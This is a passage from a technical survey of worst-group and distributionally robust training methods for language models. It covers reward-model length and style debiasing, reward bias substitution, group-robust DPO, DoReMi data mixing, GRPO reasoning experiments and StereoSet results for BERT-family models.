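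Style also has many attributes. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length, the number of paragraphs, word overlap, exclamation marks and bold text. If each can favour either the chosen or the rejected answer, there are 32 groups. These attributes are also correlated with each other. In the data used by Wang and colleagues, the weak correlations between the weights and formatting nearly vanished among pairs of similar length, so most of the apparent effect of formatting came from length.

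In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues try to avoid listing the spurious attributes in advance. They assume that hidden spurious and non-spurious variables generate the text. They prove that the non-spurious variables can be recovered under their assumptions, even without a proxy for the spurious ones, and report that their method makes reward models more robust on synthetic and real data.

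*RewardExplainer* (2026) instead generates explanations of a reward model's preferences and keeps those that appear unrelated to quality. It then rewrites rejected answers to add the suspected attribute, such as needless formatting, and fine-tunes the reward model on the new pairs. In effect, this creates the minority group, in which the rejected answer has the attribute. The method depends on rewriting answers without changing their quality and on separating harmless style from useful detail.

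### A corrected reward model can lead to a new bias

A classifier's predictions do not change the photographs it will see, but a reward model's scores determine what the language model learns to write. Correcting one attribute can therefore push the language model towards another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tested this by training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on rewards from which they subtracted a penalty for length:

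$$\tilde{R}(x, y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - \lambda \, \frac{n_{\text{tok}}(y)}{100}$$

where $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens. They ran four random seeds for each value of λ.

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 56% | 41% |

The length penalty controlled length as intended, but the model became more confident and much less accurate when it had to write an answer. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy. A likely reason for the overconfidence is that hedging makes answers longer, so a length penalty discourages it, and reward models already tend to score hedged answers lower.

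Flattery could be another substitute. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a preference for short answers could favour flattery. But in the training experiment, flattery did not change significantly.

Tests on a fixed set of answers may miss such effects. Lamparth and colleagues constructed four cases with the same reward model, correction and test data, but a different initial language model. All four had identical scores on the test data, but training led to a clean improvement in the first, an improvement with a new bias in the second, a new bias without improvement in the third and overcorrection in the fourth. The proof uses a simplified linear setting and shows that this can happen, but not how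 often. The result applies to RM-Bench and to any worst-group accuracy calculated from fixed pairs.

Even on fixed data, the result can depend on how researchers measure the bias. When Lamparth and colleagues pooled all prompts, an earlier correction for length reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But a language model chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those, all four state-of-the-art reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the correlation was stronger than the original one.

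Reward models have no agreed worst-group test. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different language models, or to select among their answers, and then measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough reported results to rule out a new bias.

### Worst-group preference optimisation

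DPO does not need a separate reward model, because it trains the language model on the preference pairs directly. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, replaced its average loss with that of the worst group:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x, y^+, y^-) \sim P_g}\left[-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

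Here π is the language model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed copy of it from before this stage, and β is a constant. The difference in brackets replaces the difference in rewards. The algorithm updates the group weights multiplicatively, as in group DRO.

Their groups are sets of people. For the main experiment, they fine-tuned Gemma-2B on survey questions with answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating each country's most common answer as the preferred one. Over five seeds, the worst-group method had a lower loss and higher accuracy on the worst-performing country than the same training with an average loss. Both used a squared loss instead of the logistic one. The paper shows these results only in graphs.

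In simulations with two groups and 300 preference pairs, fixed weights based on group size achieved much of the worst-group method's benefit when the groups differed only in size. When the groups were equal in size but one was harder to learn, fixed weights had no effect, but the worst-group method still helped. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers little advantage when the groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

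Using the method against length bias is still only a proposal. The groups in the formula could be the pairs in which the longer response was preferred and the pairs in which the shorter one was. Ramesh and colleagues add the country to the prompt so that the model can adapt its answer, but this part of the design would have to change. Adding "shorter preferred" to the prompt would reveal which answer won, and no one would know which label to use for a new prompt.

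*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) later introduced a version that needs no groups and guards against shifts in the preference data as a whole. This helps when nobody has recorded whose preferences the data contain, but it does not target a particular attribute.

### Text sources in pretraining

Before any preference training, a language model learns to predict the next token of text from many sources, such as web pages, books and source code. This text has no label that a spurious attribute could predict, and the question is how much weight to give each source. In 2019, Oren and colleagues applied distributionally robust training to language modelling, with topics as the groups.

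Raw losses are misleading when the groups are sources of text. A good model can bring the loss close to zero on every group in Waterbirds, but no model can predict the next word of a conversation as reliably as the next symbol in a computer program. Group DRO on raw losses would therefore keep adding weight to the least predictable source, even if the model could no longer improve on it.

*DoReMi* (2023) therefore compares a small proxy model with a reference model. Suppose the proxy has a loss of 3.3 on forum posts and 1.2 on source code, while the reference has 3.2 and 0.8. Forum posts have the higher loss, but the gap to the reference is only 0.1, compared with 0.4 on source code. Source code is where the proxy has more left to learn. The group weights respond to this excess loss, calculated for each source *i* over its $N_i$ tokens in the batch:

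$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{N_i} \sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \max\left(\ell_{\theta, j} - \ell_{\text{ref}, j}, \; 0\right)$$

The final mixture is the average of the weights over the whole run. Taking the maximum with zero keeps the loss non-negative, as the group DRO optimiser requires, but it can also increase the weight of a source on which the proxy is no worse than the reference on average. If the proxy's loss is higher than the reference's by 1 on half of the tokens and lower by 1 on the other half, their average losses are equal, but the excess loss is 0.5.

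The results also depend on the reference model. If it was trained on little data from a source, it will predict that source poorly, which makes the excess loss small, as if the source had already been learned. DoReMi can be run in several rounds to reduce its dependence on the first reference model, with each round's weights setting the data mixture for the next one.

Preference data could need a similar correction. If annotators disagree more about pairs in which the shorter answer won, the lowest achievable loss is higher for that group, and group DRO would give extra weight to pairs with noisier labels.

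### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) train language models on mathematical problems with verifiable answers and group the problems by how often the current model solves them. Problems move between groups as the model improves, but only when their success rate has clearly crossed a boundary, so that random variation doesn't move them back and forth.

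One version of the method gives more weight to groups with a high average loss. Another leaves these weights alone and changes how many answers the model generates per problem, while keeping the total number constant. The baseline is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has the same abbreviation as the method of Ramesh and colleagues but is unrelated to it. GRPO compares the rewards of several answers to one problem:

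$$A_j = \frac{r_j - \mu}{s + \varepsilon}$$

where $r_j$ is the reward of answer *j*, μ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem, and ε is a small constant. If every answer is wrong, all the values $A_j$ are zero and the problem provides no learning signal from its rewards, however much weight it has. Generating more answers to a hard problem raises the chance that at least one is right.

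In January 2026, the team reported pass@8 results for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Pass@8 is the share of problems for which at least one of eight answers is correct. Reweighting improved it by 9.7%, 13.1% and 9.0% relative to GRPO, and reallocating the answers improved it by 10.6%, 10.6% and 9.2%. The team tested the two versions separately and left combining them to future work.

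These gains relate to problem difficulty and are not evidence that the method removes a spurious attribute. A model that relied on a shortcut would do well on problems where the shortcut works, and the method would give those problems less weight. This could help in the same way as JTT, but only if the remaining problems are hard because the shortcut fails.

### Social stereotypes in BERT models

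In *Robust Debias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) connect group DRO more closely to social bias. They fine-tuned BERT and three related models to fill in a masked word, such as "dads", in sentences about different demographic groups. Their method, RobustDebias, uses a small network to infer groups from the model's representations, giving more weight to sentences about rarer demographic categories. It then trains on the highest losses within the groups.

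The table gives StereoSet results for training data about gender, race and religion. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal.

| StereoSet stereotype score | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.2 | 65.1 | 59.2 | 62.4 |
| Group DRO with demographic groups | 59.8 | 58.6 | 58.8 | 60.6 |
| Inferred groups without demographic labels | 53.3 | 55.2 | 54.7 | 56.6 |
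| RobustDebias | 52.3 | 54.9 | 53.8 | 55.9 |

Ordinary group DRO clearly helped RoBERTa but did not help BERT. Most of the improvement came from inferring groups and concentrating on the hardest examples, and the demographic labels added about a point or less. Gandhi and colleagues trained each model once, so a difference of that size could be due to chance. StereoSet's score also averages preferences over many sentences, so it can be close to 50 even if a model strongly favours stereotypes about one group and anti-stereotypes about another.
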